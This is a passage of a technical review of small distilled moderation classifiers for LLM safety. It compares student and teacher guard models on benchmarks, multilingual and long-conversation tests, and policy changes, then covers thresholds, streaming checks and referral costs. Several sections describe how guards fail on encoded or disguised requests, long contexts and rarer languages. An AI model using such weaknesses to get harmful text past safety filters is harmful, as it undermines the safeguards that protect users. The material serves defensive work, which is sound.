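| Test | Text judged | Teacher F1, main results | Teacher F1, appendix | Student F1 |
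|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation dataset | Prompts | 0.806 | 0.788 | 0.724 ± 0.008 |
| ToxicChat | Prompts | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.628 ± 0.014 |
| HarmBench | Responses | 0.855 | 0.845 | 0.833 ± 0.001 |
| WildGuardMix | Responses | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.758 ± 0.014 |
| Average | | 0.708 | 0.705 | 0.736 ± 0.008 |

On OpenAI's dataset, the student scores 0.082 lower than its teacher in the main results and 0.065 lower in the appendix. Both gaps are far larger than the variation between training runs. A developer whose traffic resembled that dataset would lose accuracy by switching to the student, even though it scores higher on average.

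The student's higher average depends on ToxicChat, where the teacher does unusually badly. Without ToxicChat, the teacher would be ahead by 0.011, or by 0.006 using the appendix scores.

A better threshold might recover much of the loss on OpenAI's dataset, because the student's AUPRC there (0.879) is close to the teacher's, which is 0.887 in the main results and 0.875 in the appendix. Lee and colleagues claim that the student's AUPRC is higher, but this is true only when it is compared with the appendix figure.

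### Prompts and responses

The CPU recipe tested its students only on prompts, so the scores don't measure how well they would screen an assistant's responses. Responses seem harder to judge. On WildGuardMix's test set, Na measured an F1 of 87.6 on prompts and 76.4 on responses for the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner. WildGuard's figures for the same test were 88.9 and 75.4. GPT-4 also agreed with people less often on responses than on prompts.

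Some of this gap may come from the F1 measure. Assistants refuse many harmful requests, so a smaller share of responses than prompts is probably harmful in the test set, which lowers precision. Responses are also harder to classify, because the distilled student must connect the answer to the request and harmful material may appear late in a long text.

HarmAug compares a student with its own teacher on responses from two datasets. The student scores 0.058 to 0.072 higher than the teacher on WildGuardMix, the dataset it trained on, but 0.011 to 0.022 lower on HarmBench, which is a fairer test of whether its ability carries over to other responses. Its AUPRC is also slightly higher on WildGuardMix and slightly lower on HarmBench. These differences are small given how much smaller the student is than its teacher.

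LeanGuard is similarly weak on HarmBench responses, where its F1 was 81.6, against 84.5 for the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner and 85.7 for the 3-billion-parameter version. GuardReasoner is not LeanGuard's teacher, but both were trained on the same examples, so the comparison between a small encoder and larger decoders is still useful. LeanGuard had the higher average over all three tasks and equalled or beat the smaller GuardReasoner on 9 of 13 tests, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss this weakness.

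In its developer's own tests, GLiGuard, an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters, scored slightly below the best larger guards on both prompts and responses. *GLiGuard* reports an average F1 of 87.7 on prompts, compared with 89.4 for the best larger guard, and 82.7 on responses, compared with 84.1. These results suggest that a small encoder can come close to much larger guards on both tasks, but they don't show what GLiGuard lost in distillation, because the top-scoring guards were not its teachers.

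An ablation in HarmAug suggests that judging prompts and judging responses depend on different training examples. When Lee and colleagues removed the generated examples with empty responses, the student's F1 on responses barely changed, going from 0.833 to 0.834 on HarmBench and from 0.758 to 0.749 on WildGuardMix. Its F1 on prompts changed much more, rising from 0.724 to 0.763 on OpenAI's dataset and, judging by the published average, falling from 0.63 to about 0.49 on ToxicChat. A developer who wants one student for both tasks therefore needs training examples and a gold set for each.

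## Failures on unfamiliar text and changed policies

A student can match its teacher on text that resembles its training data but do much worse on other text. Researchers call a difference between training text and live text "distribution shift". Small students are especially vulnerable to it because they have less general knowledge than their teachers, often read less text at a time, and may rely on cues that worked only in their training data.

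In *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection*, Guo, Bian and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of the same 395-million-parameter encoder. They trained one only on WildJailbreak and the other on WildGuardMix and Dynahate, a collection of hate speech.

| Test | Trained on WildJailbreak | Trained on WildGuardMix and Dynahate |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.946 | 0.905 |
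| WildGuardMix | 0.861 | 0.892 |
| ToxicChat | 0.638 | 0.909 |
| Prosocial | 0.570 | 0.671 |
| Dynahate | 0.528 | 0.861 |
| ToxiGen | 0.395 | 0.808 |

Both versions have the same size and architecture, so the differences come mainly from the training data. WildJailbreak consists of requests to a chatbot, whereas ToxiGen consists of statements about minority groups, many of which are hateful but contain no slur. An encoder trained to detect harmful requests won't find any in ToxiGen. The scores in the right-hand column are somewhat inflated, because the team tried 600 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best average over its test sets.

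These scores are weighted F1, which averages the F1 for harmful text and the F1 for harmless text according to how common each is. They tend to be high on datasets that are mostly harmless. For example, Guo and colleagues report a weighted F1 of 0.925 for Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, while Lee and colleagues measured an ordinary F1 of 0.486.

The team also distilled a 395-million-parameter teacher into a 149-million-parameter student. On average, the student scored 0.003 below its teacher on the two datasets the team counts as familiar and 0.012 below on the eight others. Both losses are small, but the loss on unfamiliar text is four times as large.

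Small classifiers make some mistakes because they lack facts about the world. Guo and colleagues at Apple describe a person asking a music app for songs like "I Deserve to Bleed". A classifier that doesn't recognise the title may flag the request. A large language model has been trained on far more text and is more likely to recognise the song.

### Specialist subjects

A general classifier can miss harm in specialist text because it can't interpret the terms. Choi and colleagues tested guard models on 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law. One prompt asks how to question potential jurors in a way that excludes people with diverse viewpoints. It uses the correct legal term for jury selection and contains no alarming words.

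| Guard | Parameters | F1, prompts | F1, responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | not disclosed | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 17.3% | 9.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 71.1% | 84.2% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 84.4% | 77.4% |
| ExpGuard without specialist data | 7 billion | 85.3% | 92.0% |
| ExpGuard | 7 billion | 93.3% | 92.7% |

OpenAI's moderation service scores almost zero because a request to misstate the value of an asset fits none of its policy's categories, which cover subjects such as hate, violence and self-harm. Size doesn't explain the other differences, since the largest guard whose size is known did worst.

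Adding specialist data raised ExpGuard's F1 on prompts by 8 points but its F1 on responses by only 0.7. A harmful answer usually spells out what to do in ordinary language, so the guard needs less specialist vocabulary to judge it. It probably also helped that one model wrote the compliant answers and another wrote the refusals, because a guard could do well by distinguishing the two models' writing. Little of ExpGuard's 15-point lead over WildGuard on responses therefore comes from its knowledge of finance, medicine or law.

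To make the specialist data, Choi and colleagues collected technical terms from Wikipedia and removed the names of people, organisations and countries. GPT-4o then discarded terms with no obvious harmful use, and three annotators voted on the rest, leaving 2,646. GPT-4o wrote harmful prompts about each term, using the summary of its Wikipedia article. The team also turned Wikipedia articles on these subjects into harmless prompts, so the guard couldn't simply learn to flag jargon.

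The same process produced both the specialist data and the test, so the data probably looks more useful than it would be on real questions. Staff with banking experience checked the financial labels and agreed closely with the language models that had assigned them. Nobody with medical or legal expertise checked the rest.

This comparison doesn't show how a small student would do, because all its guards of known size have at least 7 billion parameters. In the CPU recipe of da Cruz Filho and colleagues, DistilBERT and MiniLM scored about 0.1 below their 8-billion-parameter teacher on 76 prompts seeking specialised advice, but the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student matched the teacher. Very small encoders may lack some of the knowledge they need, but the larger gaps among guards come from data and policy.

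### Other languages

*Shieldstral* compares ten guards on two multilingual benchmarks, which cover 17 and 28 languages. The table gives F1 for six of the guards. The last two columns combine the less widely used languages.

| Guard | Parameters | English prompts | Arabic prompts | Indonesian prompts | Other languages, prompts | Other languages, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 91.4% | 77.9% | 55.5% | 68.7% | 88.5% |
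| Nemotron 3.5 Safety | 4 billion | 88.7% | 83.1% | 77.0% | 83.7% | 89.6% |
| PolyGuard | 7 billion | 90.1% | 85.6% | 74.5% | 79.5% | 90.0% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 91.4% | 33.5% | 41.8% | 42.6% | 72.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 56.9% | 51.5% | 42.8% | 48.0% | 62.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 87.7% | 83.9% | 78.5% | 82.3% | 90.3% |

Shieldstral beats the 20-billion-parameter guard on English prompts but scores 13.6 points lower on prompts in the less common languages. Size alone doesn't seem to explain this gap, because Nemotron 3.5, which is almost as small as Shieldstral, does slightly better than the 20-billion-parameter guard on those prompts.

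Training data explains the results better. WildGuard and PolyGuard both have 7 billion parameters and score about the same in English. In the less common languages, WildGuard, trained for moderation on English text, loses 49 F1 points, while PolyGuard, trained for 17 languages, loses only 11. Llama Guard 4 scores poorly even in English, so its low scores probably come largely from a mismatch between its policy and the benchmarks' definitions of harm.

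Comparing guards within a column is safer than comparing languages. At least 11 languages appear in only one of the two benchmarks, so some languages have harder texts than others. This difference in difficulty may also be why the guards do so much better on responses than on prompts in the less common languages, a gap the paper doesn't explain.

A typical small student could have more trouble with languages other than English than any guard in this table. Encoders such as DistilBERT and DeBERTa were pretrained mostly on English, and their tokenizers split words in other languages into many short pieces. A developer can start from a multilingual encoder and have a multilingual teacher label text in each of its languages. Translating the English training set also helps fill gaps, but it won't supply local slang or insults that have no English equivalent.

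### Long text and conversations

A user might mention early in a conversation that he wants to frighten his former partner, and ten messages later ask how to find out when someone usually leaves for work. The question is harmful only in light of the earlier message. If each message is about 150 tokens long, only the last three fit in a student's 512-token window, while the teacher's window may hold the whole conversation.

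Cutting the conversation into pieces and scoring each one doesn't solve this, because the threat and the question end up in different pieces. Overlapping the pieces keeps neighbouring messages together but can't connect messages that are far apart. Splitting also raises more false alarms. If the student wrongly flags 2% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one piece in 18% of harmless conversations with ten pieces (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

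A model with few parameters can still have a long context window. LeanGuard uses 512 of the 8,192 tokens that its encoder, ModernBERT, can accept. A longer window requires more memory and computation, though, and training examples long enough to teach the student to use it.

In Kramár, Engels and colleagues' tests of cyberattack detection, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55.4% of the attacks in long prompts, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1%. The gap was small on short prompts. Both models could read the long prompts in full, so the size of the context window doesn't explain the difference. The larger model was probably better at finding a small amount of relevant text in a large amount of code, although the two models may also have been trained differently.

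Scoring short windows of text can also help. The team's probe that uses 10-token windows missed only 3.0% of the long attacks. This approach works when one passage is harmful by itself, but it would not connect the threat to the later question about someone's routine.

The main experiments that compare students with their own teachers tested only prompts or single exchanges, so they don't show how much worse a student does than its teacher on long conversations. Before using a student on conversations, a developer should run it and its teacher on a gold set of long ones, including some where the harm becomes clear only from messages far apart.

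### Disguised text

People who want to get past a classifier can disguise a request so that it no longer looks like the harmful text in the training data. Lee and colleagues found that both their DeBERTa student and its teacher, Llama Guard 3, coped well with several published methods of disguise. Both failed when the harmful text was in an unfamiliar encoding, with AUPRC scores below 0.5. The teacher failed despite having 18 times as many parameters as the student.

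The team then trained both models further on 25 harmful exchanges in that encoding. Every training step also included ordinary examples from WildGuardMix, to preserve what the models had already learned. After 200 steps, the student's AUPRC was above 0.9 on the encoded text and remained above 0.8 on WildGuardMix. The teacher still performed poorly on the encoded text, and its training took twice as long as the student's.

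This suggests that the student's failure came from a gap in its training data that a developer can easily fix. But the paper doesn't establish that the encoded test examples were different from the 25 used in training. If half of each batch of eight came from those 25, the student saw each one about 32 times, which is enough to memorise them. Testing the student on new encoded messages would show whether it had only memorised the examples.

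The student may also have learned to treat the encoding itself as a sign of harm, which would score well because all 25 exchanges were harmful. That might be acceptable on a service where few people have an innocent reason to use the encoding, but it could cause many false alarms on a programming assistant. Developers can guard against this by adding harmless messages in the same encoding.

The teacher's poor result is only weak evidence that large guard models are harder to update, because the team used the same learning rate and number of steps for both models. The larger one might have done better with other settings.

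Choi and colleagues found signs that some large guards also react to the disguise itself. Several, including Llama Guard 3, caught more of the harmful specialist prompts after the team disguised them. The team suspects that these guards missed the harm in the original, plain technical wording and reacted to the odd form of the disguised version.

Adding only 270 disguised specialist prompts to ExpGuard's training set also helped. ExpGuard then detected more disguised specialist prompts than any other guard in the comparison. The team had made the 270 prompts with one of the four methods used in the test, so the result is less informative about new kinds of disguise.

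### Looking up similar examples

Instead of retraining their student to give it missing knowledge, Guo and colleagues supply it with labelled examples at run time. Their system converts each incoming message into a vector and searches a database for the messages with the most similar vectors. It then places those messages and their labels before the new message in the student's input. If the database contains a harmless request that mentions "I Deserve to Bleed", that example gives the student evidence that the words can be a song title.

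Messages with similar wording can have different meanings, so the search can return misleading examples. The team's example is a harmless remark about disliking the colour black, for which the search might return a racist remark. On Dynahate, 71% of the retrieved examples had the opposite label from the message they were supposed to help classify.

The team therefore trained the teacher on misleading examples as well as helpful ones. A language model wrote some of them, and others came from different search methods or looser similarity limits. The team also scrambled some of the wording. The training loss was

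L = L_clean + λ · L_misleading

where each term is the cross-entropy on the correct label and λ sets how much the misleading examples count. The team first trained the teacher alone, then trained the teacher and student together, and finally froze the teacher and trained only the student. The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities, so this is distillation in the strict sense, although the teacher is another encoder rather than a large language model.

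In these tests, every model learned only from WildJailbreak:

| Test | No retrieval | Retrieval | Retrieval, trained on misleading examples | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 395 million | 395 million | 395 million | 149 million |
| ToxicChat | 0.638 | 0.622 | 0.689 | 0.703 |
| ToxiGen | 0.395 | 0.407 | 0.451 | 0.418 |
| Dynahate | 0.528 | 0.471 | 0.516 | 0.518 |
| Average of six tests | 0.557 | 0.563 | 0.600 | 0.592 |

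Retrieval alone hardly changed the average and made results worse on Dynahate. Training on misleading examples made retrieval useful, and the student kept most of the gain. But an average of 0.592 is still poor and far below the scores of the encoder trained on more suitable data, so retrieval doesn't make up for a narrow training set.

In the team's main experiment, which used more training data, a 149-million-parameter model trained directly averaged 0.792 over ten tests, even after 600 trials of different settings. The distilled student averaged 0.821 after 100 trials, and its teacher averaged 0.831. Distillation therefore closed about three-quarters of the gap between the directly trained model and the teacher, so much of the small model's weakness came from how the team had trained it.

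Guo and colleagues report that the student reached 98.5% of WildGuard's performance on unfamiliar datasets. "Unfamiliar" is too strong, because the student's database contained training examples from the same datasets as the test, an advantage WildGuard did not have. The comparison is more relevant to an operator who can keep collecting labelled examples from their own traffic than to one facing entirely new text. The database lookup adds about 2 milliseconds per message, for a total of less than 6.

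### When the policy changes

A policy change can make a student's verdicts wrong even if the traffic stays the same. Suppose an operator allowed discussion of legal gambling last month and forbids it this month. A student with fixed outputs will keep applying the old rule.

Some policy changes are easy if the student has a separate output for each category. The operator can ignore the output for a category that is no longer forbidden, or treat two categories the same way. If the student produces only a single harm score, the operator can't make even these changes, because there is no way to tell from the score which rule the text broke.

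Adding a category, splitting one or moving its boundary takes more work. The developer has to rewrite the policy, have the teacher relabel the affected texts, update the gold set's labels, retrain the student and choose new thresholds. Relabelling the whole corpus might take only a night, since da Cruz Filho and colleagues' teacher labelled 97,000 prompts in about eight hours. Finding suitable text can be harder, because a corpus collected under the old policy may contain hardly any examples of a new category such as gambling. The teacher must also be able to apply the new rule, so a model that can assign only a fixed list of categories is unsuitable.

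The retrieval system of Guo and colleagues is a partial alternative to retraining the student immediately. The operator could add labelled examples of the new rule to the system's database and remove old ones that contradict it. Guo and colleagues designed the database for frequent updates from user reports, staff reviews and examples that a language model writes from the policy. But they didn't test a change of policy, so it's unclear how many new examples it would take to outweigh what the student learned in training.

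When the policy changes, a guard that reads it at run time needs only a new instruction. Kazemi Rad and colleagues compared guards that read the policy with guards that do not, using policies that their own model had not seen in training. WildGuard had an F1 of 77.5% and Llama Guard 3 had 73.7%. AdaGuard, a 4-billion-parameter model that had learned to apply written rules, scored up to 88.2%, close to the 88.8% scored by Gemma 4, a general model with 26 billion parameters.

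WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 did fairly well there because the new policies came from familiar areas of safety, where a general sense of harm is often enough. They would do much worse on a rule that forbids something most people consider harmless.

### Shieldstral

In August 2026, Mistral released Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard model that takes the policy as input at run time. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* argues that no fixed set of categories suits every service, because the same text can be fine on a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. The operator writes each rule as a yes-or-no question and can add a definition of what counts as unsafe. Shieldstral processes the question and the message together in one pass and computes its score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

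Calling Shieldstral a distilled model would be misleading. According to *Shieldstral*, 45.2 million of the model's 54.1 million training examples came from public text datasets and kept their original labels. The team checked these labels with a language model and removed examples where its answer differed. For another 4.4 million examples, about 8% of the total, a language model wrote both the text and the questions, with the label fixed in advance by its instructions. This generated text counts as distillation only in a very loose sense. The remaining 4.5 million examples involved images. Shieldstral was trained on hard "yes" and "no" answers, not on a teacher's probabilities.

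On standard text benchmarks, Shieldstral's average F1 was 84.9%, matching gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which has nearly seven times as many parameters. On a test of unfamiliar rules, Shieldstral scored 91.3% and the larger model scored 94.1%. The larger model wrote out its reasoning before answering, while Shieldstral output only one token.

Shieldstral tied with gpt-oss-safeguard on standard benchmarks, but the comparison may understate gpt-oss-safeguard's performance. Shieldstral's team ran it at its highest level of reasoning effort, which was its worst setting in Kazemi Rad and colleagues' tests, where its F1 on new policies was 77.7% at the highest level and 86.7% at the lowest. Those tests used a different format, with several policies at once, so the same pattern might not hold on Shieldstral's benchmarks. Rerunning the comparison at low effort would show whether the two guards still tie.

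The test of unfamiliar rules has 52 narrow categories. For each one, a language model wrote some texts that broke the rule and others that broke only a neighbouring rule. When asked about physical violence, for example, the guard has to answer "no" to a text about a kidnapping, even though the text is harmful. A guard with a fixed policy can't make this distinction if it only outputs "unsafe". If the two kinds of text were equally common, flagging everything would give it an F1 of 67%. On theft, WildGuard scored 55.7%, Shieldstral 89.2% and gpt-oss-safeguard 96.0%. WildGuard has more than twice as many parameters as Shieldstral, so its low score comes from its fixed policy rather than its size.

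The average scores of the two guards that read the policy differ by 2.8 points, but their scores in some categories differ much more. Shieldstral scored 77.9% on identity deception, compared with 96.0% for the larger guard, but 90.3% on bullying, compared with 74.7% for the larger guard. An operator who writes a new rule should therefore test it on some labelled examples, whichever guard they use.

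Training contributed a lot to these results. Before safety training, the model underlying Shieldstral answered "no" to every question in a similar test, so including a policy in a small general model's input doesn't guarantee that the model can apply it. The remaining gap to the larger guard could come from size, reasoning or both, and the team didn't test a larger Shieldstral or one that reasons.

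Ten of this test's 12 broad groups of rules, including violence, privacy and hate, also have counterparts in Shieldstral's training data, although the narrow categories have different names and boundaries. The test shows that Shieldstral can apply new definitions of familiar harms. It is weaker evidence that Shieldstral would do well on a rule like Roblox's ban on asking for donations, which has little to do with harm in the usual sense.

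This flexibility requires more computation. Shieldstral has about 45 times as many parameters as DistilBERT and runs on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, whereas DistilBERT runs well on an ordinary processor. An operator who wants a separate score for each of seven categories must also query Shieldstral seven times, while an encoder produces all seven scores in one pass. The encoder is cheaper for heavy traffic under a stable policy. If the rules change every few weeks, the savings may not cover the cost of relabelling and retraining, and a guard that takes the policy as input becomes more attractive.

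## Filtering live output: thresholds, timing and referral to the teacher

A deployed student gives every message a score, and the operator has to decide which scores are high enough to act on. Most of the experiments described so far used a threshold of 0.5. This makes models easy to compare, but there is no particular reason to use 0.5 on live traffic.

### Calibration and ranking

A student is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are harmful. It ranks well if harmful texts score higher than harmless ones. Squaring every score would turn a calibrated 0.8 into 0.64, which no longer matches the frequency, but the texts would stay in the same order, so AUPRC wouldn't change.

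With calibrated scores, an operator can work out the threshold from the costs of the two kinds of error. Suppose that passing a harmful message does m units of damage and blocking a harmless one does a units. Blocking a text with score p is worthwhile if pm is greater than (1 − p)a, which means

p > a / (a + m)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm and the student's scores are calibrated probabilities of harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. If the scores aren't calibrated, this formula gives the wrong threshold, and the operator has to test different thresholds on labelled texts instead. Such testing works for any student that generally scores harmful texts above harmless ones.

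The guard that ranks best isn't always the best calibrated. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared a dozen guards with their own LLaDA-Guard, which scores a text by how well it fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe". These are some of their results, with F1 measured at a threshold of 0.5:

| Guard | AUPRC, six datasets | F1, six datasets | AUPRC, ToxicChat | F1, ToxicChat |
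|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 94.1% | 82.8% | 89.8% | 68.9% |
| LLaDA-Guard, 8 billion | 92.7% | 84.9% | 84.5% | 77.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 77.3% | 35.3% | 59.7% | 17.0% |

Qwen3Guard ranks texts better than LLaDA-Guard but has a lower F1, especially on ToxicChat. Its expected calibration error is 13.8%, compared with 8.8% for LLaDA-Guard. A better threshold would probably reduce the difference in F1. ShieldGemma's F1 is far lower than expected from how well it ranks texts, apparently because it gives few texts a score of at least 0.5.

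Calibration also depends on how common harmful text is. About 32% of the CPU recipe's training corpus is harmful. Suppose a student is calibrated on that corpus and then screens traffic in which only 0.1% of messages are harmful. If the harmful and harmless messages otherwise resemble those in the corpus, the odds that any given message is harmful fall by a factor of about 470. A score of 0.96, which meant odds of 24 to 1 in favour of harm on the corpus, now means odds of about 20 to 1 against, or a 5% probability of harm.

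### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Operators often avoid this problem by choosing a false-positive rate they can tolerate, such as 1%, then finding the lowest threshold that stays within it and measuring recall there. That recall depends only on how the student ranks texts, so poor calibration doesn't lower it.

Na compared LeanGuard, his encoder, with a guard that writes out its reasoning before classifying an item. At a false-positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Their average F1 scores differ by less than a point, so F1 does not show this gap.

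The reasoning guard does badly because its scores cluster near 0 and 1. Suppose a guard gives nearly the same top score to 60% of harmful texts and 3% of harmless ones, and orders the texts within this group randomly. To lower the false-positive rate from 3% to 1%, the operator has to stop flagging two-thirds of the group, which reduces recall from 60% to 20%. Rescaling the scores can't help because it doesn't change the order of the texts. Na used only the probability of the verdict token as the score, so another way of scoring the reasoning guard might better separate harmful texts from harmless ones.

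LeanGuard missed more than half of the harmful items. A guard with a decent F1 score can still miss most harmful items once the operator limits false alarms.

Setting a strict threshold also requires a lot of harmless text. With 600 harmless prompts, as in the CPU recipe's test, a false-alarm rate of 1% means only six false alarms, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.2%. With 10,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

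If harm is rare, an operator can estimate the false-positive rate from unlabelled live traffic. For example, when 0.1% of messages are harmful, a threshold that flags 1% of all messages has a false-positive rate between 0.9% and 1.0%. The operator still needs labelled harmful texts to measure recall.

### A million messages

Suppose a service handles a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful. The next table uses the recall and false-positive rates from the CPU recipe's benchmark and includes LeanGuard's result at 1% for comparison. Na measured LeanGuard on different texts, so its row is only a rough guide.

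| Classifier | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 student | 70.8% | 3.8% | 708 | 37,962 | 1.8% |
| DistilBERT | 77.1% | 10.3% | 771 | 102,897 | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 73.6% | 4.8% | 736 | 47,952 | 1.5% |
| LeanGuard, strict threshold | 44.8% | 1.0% | 448 | 9,990 | 4.3% |

The Qwen2.5 student's precision was 99.4% on the recipe's mostly harmful benchmark, but it is only 1.8% on this traffic. If the operator blocked every flagged message, it would block about 54 harmless messages for each harmful one.

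The ratio of recall to the false-positive rate explains the drop, because a flag multiplies the odds that a message is harmful by this ratio. For the Qwen2.5 student, the ratio is 0.708 / 0.038, or about 18.6, so a flag raises the odds from 1:999 to about 1:54.

The student should do better than this on ordinary traffic, because da Cruz Filho and colleagues weighted their 600 harmless prompts towards text that looks harmful. If the false-positive rate on everyday messages were a tenth as high, the student would raise about 3,800 false alarms, and precision would be 16%. For half of its flags to be correct, the rate would have to fall to 0.07%, or one harmless message in 1,400.

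An operator can set two thresholds. The software automatically blocks messages that score above the higher one and sends those that score between the two for another check.

### When to check an answer

A prompt is complete when it arrives, but an assistant writes its answer one token at a time. The operator can check the answer at the end, at intervals or after every token. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens and the assistant writes 50 a second. The last column counts the answer tokens that an encoder has to process:

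| Method | Wait before text appears | Harmful text the user may see | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the answer, check at the end | 10 seconds | None, if the student catches it | 500 |
| Show the answer, check at the end | None | All of it | 500 |
| Hold and check each 50-token chunk | 1 second | Earlier chunks that passed | 2,750 |
| Show and check each token | Almost none | Whatever comes before the alarm | 125,250 |

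An encoder has to process the answer from the start at every check, so checking a 500-token answer after every token means processing about 250 times as many tokens as checking once at the end. A decoder can store its earlier results and process only the new tokens, so it processes 500 tokens in total however often the operator checks. Guards that check every token are therefore usually decoders or probes inside the chat model.

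The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard with two classification heads, one for the user's prompt and one for the assistant's answer. The prompt goes to the assistant and the guard at the same time, and the operator's software can stop the conversation based on the prompt's label. If the conversation continues, the guard labels each token safe, unsafe or controversial as soon as the assistant writes it.

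Training a streaming guard is harder because an ordinary teacher judges the whole answer and doesn't mark where the harm begins. According to *Kelp* (2025), Qwen3Guard's developers used large models to label individual tokens, which adds to the cost of annotation. Kelp, another streaming guard, needs only one label per answer. Its developers report a higher F1 than Qwen3Guard's streaming version in most of their own tests on public datasets, but that doesn't mean Kelp stops harmful answers sooner.

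*NExT-Guard* (2026) uses the usual scoring rule for streaming guards, which counts an answer as flagged unsafe if the guard raises an alarm at any point. An alarm at the tenth token therefore scores the same as one at the last token, when the user has already read everything. A developer should also measure how much harmful text appears before the alarm.

Checking every token also gives a guard more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000 and the errors are independent, it will stop 4.9% of harmless 500-token answers. Errors on neighbouring tokens usually occur together, so the real figure is lower, but it still rises with the length of the answer. The operator can require an alarm to persist for several tokens before stopping the answer. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) uses a "debounced" rule of this kind to test its guard, StreamGuard.

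StreamGuard tries to predict whether a partial answer will become harmful. Its developers generate possible continuations and have an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard score them, so this is also a form of distillation. For example, if Qwen3Guard judged six of eight continuations harmful, the student's target at that point could be 0.75. Forecasting can stop an answer before the harmful part, but it may also stop one that would have been harmless.

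Even without forecasting, a guard may react too early. Lek and colleagues tested several guards on prompts from XSTest, many of which look harmful but aren't, revealing a tenth of each prompt at a time. Most guards' scores often jumped from low to nearly certain when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, even if the rest of the prompt made it harmless. LLaDA-Guard's scores changed more gradually. The test used prompts, but a guard that reacts this way to an assistant's answer would cut it off before reaching the part that shows it is harmless. Waiting for the end of a sentence would give the guard more context but add a short delay.

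### What referral costs

Referral means sending some items to the teacher for a second judgement. If the student costs c_s per item, the teacher costs c_t, and the operator refers a share r of the items, the average cost is

C = c_s + r · c_t

Lee and colleagues paid $0.022 to run their DeBERTa student over a test set and $0.083 to run its teacher. Referring 10% of the items to the teacher would bring the total to $0.022 + 0.1 × $0.083 = $0.0303, about 37% of the cost of using the teacher alone. Most of that is the cost of the student, so halving the number of referrals would save only 5 percentage points. With a much cheaper student, such as one that runs on an ordinary processor, referrals would account for nearly all the cost.

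According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), a cheap first model saves money only when the share of items it settles is larger than the ratio of its cost to the next model's. At Lee and colleagues' prices, the student has to settle at least 26.5% of items, or it would be cheaper to send everything straight to the teacher.

The rule can mislead when there are three stages, such as a word-count model, an encoder and the teacher. Suppose they use 1, 2 and 100 units of compute per item. In one of the paper's examples, the first stage settles nothing and the second settles 99% of what reaches it, leaving 1% for the teacher. The system then averages 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 units per item, far fewer than the teacher's 100, even though its first stage is useless.

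In another example with the same prices, the first stage settles 10% of items, the second settles a different 80%, and the last 10% go to the third. The first stage fails the rule because it settles only 10% of items but costs half as much as the second. But removing it would raise the total cost from 12.8 to 22 units, because the second stage would send that first 10% to the expensive third model. An operator should therefore compare the cost of the whole system with and without a stage.

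Large laboratories use the same idea. Kramár and colleagues at Google trace it to a 2001 object detector whose first layer used little compute to reject most of the image regions that contained nothing of interest. They report that Anthropic's combination of a probe and a language-model classifier keeps most of the larger classifier's performance while using little more compute than the probe.

Prices estimated from a test set are approximate, because real messages can be longer or shorter. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's researchers estimated the overhead of an earlier system from 1,000 exchanges sampled from Claude's production traffic. They used the average prompt and answer lengths to calculate how many tokens each classifier would read and write.

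Referral adds delay as well as cost. A referred message goes through both models in turn, so a few users can wait longer than they would with the teacher alone, even when the average delay is short.

### Referring only flagged items

The simplest policy is to refer whatever the student flags and let the teacher decide. In the example of a million messages, the Qwen2.5 student would refer 38,670, or 3.9%. This removes many false alarms with little extra compute, but the teacher never receives the 292 harmful messages that the student passed, so the system's recall can't exceed the student's 70.8%.

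Recall will usually be lower than that, because the teacher will also reject some correct flags. On the recipe's 5,761 harmful prompts, the student flagged 4,078 and the teacher flagged 4,241. Both models must have flagged at least 2,558 of the same prompts and at most 4,078, so requiring them to agree would give a recall between 44% and 71% on that benchmark.

If the two models' errors were independent, the teacher would confirm 521 of the student's 708 correct flags and only about 1,800 of its false ones, raising precision from 1.8% to 22%. But the student was trained on this teacher's judgements, so they probably share many mistakes. In that case, the teacher would confirm more of both the correct and the false flags.

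To lose less recall, the operator can lower the student's threshold so that it refers more items. How well this works depends on the student's ranking. *WebOverlay* (2026) reports an experiment on a different task, detecting pop-ups and banners that cover web pages. A cheap first model decided which of 2,364 pages to send to a better one:

| Threshold of the first model | Pages the better model skips | Overlays lost |
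|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.1% | None |
| 0.20 | 11.4% | 5.0% |
| 0.30 | 37.4% | 21.0% |
| 0.40 | 53.3% | 31.0% |
| 0.50 | 63.6% | 39.8% |

Skipping 63.6% of the pages at random would have lost about 63.6% of the overlays, so the first model was only moderately better than chance. To lose no more than 5% of the overlays, it had to pass on almost nine pages in ten. The paper recommends running the better model on every page and using the two-stage version only when traffic is too heavy for that. A good moderation student should rank texts far better than the first model did, but its developer can draw up the same table from a gold set before deciding whether to use two stages.

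### Referring uncertain items

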